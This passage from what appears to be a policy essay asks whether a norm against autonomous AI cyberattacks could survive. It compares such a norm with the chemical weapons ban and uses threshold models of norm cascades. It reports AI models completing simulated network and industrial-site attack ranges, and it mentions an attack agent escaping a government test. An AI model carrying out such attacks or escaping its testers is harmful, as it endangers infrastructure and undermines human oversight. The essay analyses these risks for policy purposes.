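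The word "aspirational" is now out of date. The September cases and the intrusion Google described in November came after CSIS wrote, and in several of them people did little except choose victims and collect the proceeds. The point about familiar methods has held up better. Anthropic agrees that none of the operations it described depended on a technique new to defenders.

Attackers are also limited by the need to get into a network in the first place. According to CSIS, 82 percent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and many attackers logged in with stolen or leaked passwords. The UK AISI ranges don't test this step, because the model starts inside the network. An agent that can take over a company's network in an afternoon still needs a way in, and a government that wants a particular target may need months, an insider or a supplier's help to get one. Agents are making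 access easier to get, since the ShinyHunters affiliates used automated searches to find huge numbers of exposed passwords and keys. But a search that finds thousands of careless companies may not find a way into the particular power station a military wants to attack.

Industrial equipment used to be a further barrier, because the computers that run pumps, turbines and substations differ from those in offices. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the UK AISI range that simulates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt didn't test what it could do to the machinery. By May, a newer version of the same model had finished the range in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower has no defenders, so a real plant might be harder to attack. Still, if a shortage of skilled attackers has been the main protection for power grids, as Maschmeyer's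 work on Ukraine suggests, governments have less time to agree on a rule for grids than the record of past attacks suggests.

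## What repeated, deniable violations do to a weapons norm

If attack agents keep spreading, a norm against using them would be violated often from the start, and many of the attackers would deny it. The norm against chemical weapons has faced a similar problem since the 1980s. Several governments have used banned chemicals and denied it, and the penalties have ranged from almost nothing to cruise missile strikes.

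### Iraq and the muted response

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and soon added tabun, a nerve agent. UN experts visited Iran in March 1984 and confirmed both. That month the Security Council condemned the use of gas without saying who was responsible, and it did not name Iraq until 1986. It imposed no sanctions over the gas during the war. The United States wanted to prevent an Iranian victory and continued to share intelligence with Iraq. When Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, killing several thousand people, American officials suggested at first that Iran shared the blame.

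For most of the Iran-Iraq War, Iraq denied using gas. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it but said that Iran had used gas first. This excuse did not challenge the norm, because many parties to the Geneva Protocol, including Iraq, had reserved the right to use gas in retaliation for a gas attack.

The weak response may have encouraged others. Iran later acknowledged that it had built up a chemical weapons capability during the war, and the United States accused Libya of using gas in Chad in 1987. In the longer run, the norm grew stronger. Price (2013) notes that governments had long quietly tolerated the use of gas outside the industrialized world, but that after this war they agreed to a much broader ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The end of the Cold War also made that treaty possible, so it was not only a reaction to Iraq.

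### Syria

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people by the American count. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin was used but had no authority to name the attacker. The government and the rebels each denied responsibility. President Obama threatened airstrikes. Russia and the United States then negotiated a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals.

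Within weeks of the attack, Price argued that it had strengthened the taboo. He took the denials as a sign that nobody could admit to using gas and still hope to be recognized as a legitimate government. Other weapons had already killed about 100,000 people in Syria, and no outside power had been moved to act. *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, a master's thesis, attributes the convention's success in this case largely to clear procedures for verification and disarmament, and to a powerful state that could credibly threaten force and chose to restrain itself.

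His optimism now looks premature. The Syrian government had kept some sarin and also began dropping chlorine, which it could buy legally. By 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, had counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in April 2017, and struck again with Britain and France a year later. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the government for several attacks. OPCW members suspended Syria's vote in 2021. Reports of attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government was winning the war and had less use for gas.

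Price was right about imitators, though. He had seen no "stampede" of governments waiting to follow Syria, and none came.

### Salisbury and Navalny

In March 2018, Russian military intelligence officers put Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer living in Salisbury who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and in December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that Vladimir Putin must have authorized the operation. Russia denied any involvement, and two of the men Britain accused said on Russian television that they had gone to Salisbury to see its cathedral.

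More than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats within weeks of the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, England. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) contrasts this response with the silence that followed another alleged chemical attack. In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Russia, added the Novichok family to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

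None of this prevented a second poisoning, that of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who collapsed on a flight from Siberia in August 2020. A German military laboratory found a Novichok-type agent, and French and Swedish laboratories and the OPCW confirmed the finding. Putin said that if Russian agents had wanted to kill Navalny, they would have finished the job. The EU and Britain sanctioned six officials and a research institute, a milder response than after Salisbury, perhaps because the victim was a Russian attacked in Russia. Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain and four other European governments said that samples from his body contained a different poison, epibatidine, which Russia also denied using.

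No other government is known to have copied the Salisbury attack. The United States held North Korea responsible for killing its leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX in a Malaysian airport, but that killing happened a year before Salisbury.

### Gas in Ukraine's trenches

The chemicals used in Ukraine are mostly milder, but the reported violations are far more frequent. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions filled with riot-control agents or toxic chemicals, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). In the September 2024 attack that Ukraine itself investigated, a drone dropped a grenade containing the tear gas CS into a trench.

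Using CS in war is more serious than its legal use by police in many countries might suggest. Reuters has also reported Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open. American troops used tear gas in a similar way in Vietnam, and the convention closed that loophole by forbidding armies to use riot-control agents as a method of warfare.

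There is less public evidence for the use of chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it, and in July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence did the same, but the laboratory results from the trench concern only CS.

Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. In July 2026 it gave the OPCW material that included reports of chloropicrin smoke grenades at Ukrainian positions, according to *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026) in Российская газета, the Russian government's newspaper. Фенин's *Следствие везли* (2026) reports that Russia has also asked the OPCW to send experts to the country and expects them in 2027.

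The penalties for gas attacks in Ukraine have been modest compared with the heavy sanctions Russia already faces over the war. Western governments have sanctioned some of the units and officers involved, and Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. It got 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the news agency UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). That week, officials from 34 countries and the EU called for an immediate end to the use of gas in Ukraine, but most of the convention's 193 members did not join them.

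Sudan may have followed. In 2025 the United States accused it of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) cites Syria, Russia and North Korea as evidence that the norm is eroding, and attributes the erosion to inconsistent enforcement. Enforcement has been inconsistent, but in more than forty years only a handful of governments have faced well-supported accusations, and none has claimed a general right to use gas.

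### When a norm dies and when it shrinks

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six cases to study what happens to a strong norm when its challengers are more powerful than its defenders. They found that a precise norm dies if its environment is changing quickly, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. They also found that governments keep a vague norm in a stable environment but apply it to fewer situations.

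Submarine warfare fits the first pattern. A 1936 agreement required a submarine to make sure that a merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking it. By the Second World War, merchant ships could radio for help and sail in armed convoys, so a submarine that obeyed the rule risked destruction. The rule was too clear to interpret more loosely, so it soon collapsed in practice. The norm against mercenaries weakened more slowly because governments could hire private security companies and argue that the companies' employees were not mercenaries.

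In an earlier article, Panke and Petersohn traced this kind of collapse to violations that nobody punishes. In their account, a norm has disappeared once other governments stop calling the new practice a violation.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, object that both norms still exist. They argue that norms can survive a great deal of noncompliance because each one belongs to a larger set of related rules, and that governments usually modify or replace a norm instead of abandoning it. The Nuremberg trials give them some support. The judges treated the submarine rules as still in force and found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them, but did not count this toward his sentence, partly because the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

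The disagreement is partly about what to measure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that different scholars look at a norm's legal status, how far governments comply with it, or whether governments agree on it, and often reach competing conclusions. Percy and Sandholtz are probably right that few norms vanish, but a norm that survives mainly in legal texts does little to protect a ship's crew from being torpedoed.

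### What governments argue about

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, think the type of argument matters more than the number of violations. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the rule but disagrees about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, someone argues that the rule doesn't deserve obedience.

Disputes over how a rule applies do less harm than disputes over its validity, because both sides still accept the rule. No drafter can foresee every case, so governments always argue about unclear ones, and these arguments often clarify the rule. A dispute over validity is about whether the rule deserves to be obeyed. If it spreads, governments stop condemning violations, and violations become common. With the ban on commercial whaling, for example, governments first argued about how to apply it and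 later about whether it was justified. Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann add that an endless dispute can wear a norm down, because governments no longer know what it requires. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about both dangers. In the recent cases it covers, governments turned against a norm itself when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly.

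By this standard, the chemical weapons norm is stronger than the number of attacks suggests. Iraq claimed that Iran had used them first, Syria blamed the rebels, and Russia blames Ukraine, but none of them argued that chemical weapons should be legal. A worse sign is that Russia voted against giving the OPCW power to name culprits and calls the team that does so illegitimate. Similar complaints about fairness preceded attacks on other norms.

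Commentators made the most direct challenge to the norm's validity in 2013 by asking why gas should be a red line when rifles had killed far more Syrians. Price found this troubling. He accepts that gas may be no worse a way to die, but argues that the norm at least prompted outside governments to act. He also fears that if the world cannot keep this limit, it is unlikely to keep the limits on biological and nuclear weapons.

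Panke and Petersohn's theory gives a similar result for a different reason. The ban on gas is precise, and warfare is changing quickly now that a cheap drone can drop a gas grenade into a trench. Those conditions would endanger the ban if its violators were stronger than its defenders, but so far the violators are not stronger. The convention can also adapt, because it covers any toxic chemical held for a forbidden purpose.

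A flat ban on autonomous cyberattacks would be in a weaker position because it would be precise, models improve every few months, and the likely challengers include the strongest cyber powers. Panke and Petersohn would expect such a norm to disappear if it ever formed. A vaguer rule, such as a requirement for "appropriate" human control, might last longer, but only because each government could interpret it to permit what its agents were already doing. The simple limits Schelling preferred therefore have a drawback, which is that rivals can recognize them but can't adapt them when circumstances change.

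Disputes over whether the norm applied would also be harder to settle than with gas. A laboratory can establish that a grenade contained CS, but governments might argue indefinitely about whether an intrusion was autonomous or whether a power station served the army.

### Ten states and one mistaken attack

A norm can also collapse without anyone arguing against it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2, the riot would stop at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a radical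 mob and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

The same reasoning can apply to ten states deciding whether to use attack agents. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The state with threshold 0 attacks whatever the others do. The other nine each need to see at least two violators before they attack, so use stops at one state.

Now a criminal gang uses an agent to attack a bank, and investigators wrongly blame a government outside the ten. The ten states now believe there are two violators, so both states with a threshold of 2 join in. That brings the apparent total to four, three real violators and one falsely accused, which is enough for the states with thresholds of 3 and 4. The number of attacking states rises from one to three, then five, seven, nine and ten.

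Small changes to the story have large effects.

| What happens | States attacking in the end |
|---|---|
| One state attacks and the others know it | 1 |
| Investigators also blame a criminal attack on a government | 10 |
| They make that mistake, but the first state's own attack stays secret | 1 |
| They correct the mistake before any state reacts | 1 |
| They correct it after two more states have joined in | 10 |
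| They make the mistake, but penalties have raised every other state's threshold by one | 1 |
| They make the mistake, but one of the states with threshold 2 would never attack | 9 |
| They make the mistake, but neither state with threshold 2 would ever attack | 1 |

A correction helps only if it comes before two more states join in, because by then there are three real violators, enough to draw in the rest. The example also suggests that campaigners should focus on the two states most easily tempted, since persuading them would prevent the cascade. Persuading states with high thresholds would not stop it from starting.

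Accidents make a cascade more likely. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to each person's decision and found that it could start a cascade that would otherwise have stalled. At one of the noise levels they used, a state that normally waits for two violators before attacking would still attack about 12 percent of the time in each round after seeing only one. With two such states, the chance that at least one attacks in a given round is about 22 percent. An agent that escaped from a government's test could have the same effect as one of these random attacks.

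Nobody knows any government's real threshold, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. The model counts every violator equally, though an American attack would probably set a more influential example than a North Korean one. A government that sees a violation may also punish it instead of copying it. Still, Crokidakis (2026) lists abrupt collapse among the patterns that appear when many people decide whether to follow a rule, as with taxes or traffic laws.

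Several violations of the norm against gas have led almost no other governments to use it, which suggests that most would do so only after many more violations. It would probably take fewer violations for governments to start using autonomous cyberattack agents, because many more of them want these than want gas.

### How deniability cuts both ways

In the ten-state example, the criminal attack does no harm if the first state's attack stays secret. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz similarly argued in 1968 that people obey everyday rules partly because they don't know how many others are cheating. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, apply this idea to international rules, focusing on nuclear proliferation. They argue that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how common violations are and by making each one look more threatening. Governments that know this, they argue,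 choose carefully what to reveal.

Secrecy can also weaken enforcement, though. *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?* (Groeber and Rauhut, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which inspectors earn rewards for catching violators. When inspectors believe that violations are rare, they inspect less, violators notice that they are less likely to get caught, and violations increase. Ignorance seems to help only where group members enforce the rule on one another.

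Governments judge each other's conduct, while intelligence agencies and security companies hunt for intruders. The norm would fare best if those hunting for intruders suspected the worst but diplomats heard little about their suspicions. That is hard to arrange because security companies attract customers by publishing what they find.

Deniability is more dangerous when it leads people to blame the wrong government. Since agents can imitate other attackers, honest mistakes are likely. A state that wanted to weaken the norm could also stage an attack and let suspicion fall on a rival. The damage would be greatest if the blame fell on a government that others had thought was keeping the rule, whereas wrongly blaming Russia for one more attack would change few minds.

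When evidence is incomplete, investigators who stay silent let the real attacker escape, but those who accuse too soon may give other states an example of a violation that never happened. Even an accurate accusation can do some of the same harm unless a penalty comes with it. After Salisbury, governments revealed the violation, expelled diplomats and tightened the treaty, so other states learned about the attack and its consequences together. In *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, a study of the ban on torture, Lesch (2023) similarly argues that violations can develop a norm, depending on how international institutions respond.

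### What a denial shows

Price's reading of the Syrian denials matches Finnemore and Sikkink's view that excuses are evidence of a norm. If nobody objected to the use of gas, Russia would have no reason to deny using it.

But governments often deny spying, assassination and other acts only to avoid the consequences. Some denials are barely meant to be believed. With his remark about finishing the job, Putin rejected the accusation while reminding other opponents what Russian agents could do. A government that denies an attack in this way can frighten its enemies and still give friendly governments a reason not to punish it.

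Comparing what a government denies with what it admits can help show whether it denies things out of shame or convenience. Russia openly fires missiles at Ukrainian cities but denies using tear gas, which kills far fewer people and has brought far lighter sanctions. A gas grenade involves no secret technique, so the most likely reason for the denial is the rule against using it, or at least the trouble Russia would face at the OPCW for admitting a violation. This is better evidence of a norm than a denial of hacking, which also protects a spy agency's methods.

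The norm against chemical weapons seems weaker at the front in Ukraine. In December 2023 a Russian marine brigade posted on Telegram that it was dropping gas grenades on Ukrainian positions. If Ukraine's count of such attacks is even roughly right, they have become routine. Denial shows that admitting the act would harm the violator, but not that the norm is preventing violations.

If a government were accused of an autonomous cyberattack, what it denied would matter more than whether it denied anything. Saying "we didn't do it" would reveal little about its view of such attacks. If it admitted the attack but insisted that an officer had approved every step, it would imply that an unsupervised attack is shameful. No government appears to have felt the need to make that claim yet.

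### Can a norm survive use by criminals?

A norm among states can survive criminal use, as the norm against chemical weapons has. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Two decades later, Islamic State used mustard gas in Syria and Iraq. No government cited either group's attacks as a reason to use gas, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect two years after the Tokyo attack. It was clear that non-state groups were responsible, and governments prosecuted or fought them.

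Privateering is a closer parallel to state hacking. For centuries, governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels for profit. In 1856 the main European powers agreed in the Declaration of Paris to stop. The rule largely held even though piracy continued, because a government could comply by issuing no more licenses.

Governments that use proxies have not made a similar break with criminal hackers. Some tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners, and others hire them when they are useful. The American program that lets private companies hack foreign criminals under federal control somewhat resembles a return to licensing, although the companies target criminals rather than merchants. As long as governments keep ties to criminal hackers, other states can reasonably suspect that a government is behind a criminal attack, and in the ten-state example that suspicion is enough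 to start the cascade.

Frequent criminal use could also make the method seem ordinary, as happened with bombing but not with gas. If gangs use agents to rob companies every week, people may come to see autonomous attacks as routine crime, like credit card theft, and a state that launched one would lose little standing. A rule against attacking hospitals is less vulnerable to this, because people can keep condemning such attacks however common the tool becomes.

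States could protect either rule by arresting the criminals who break it, which would also make false blame less likely. Russia briefly did this with the REvil gang.
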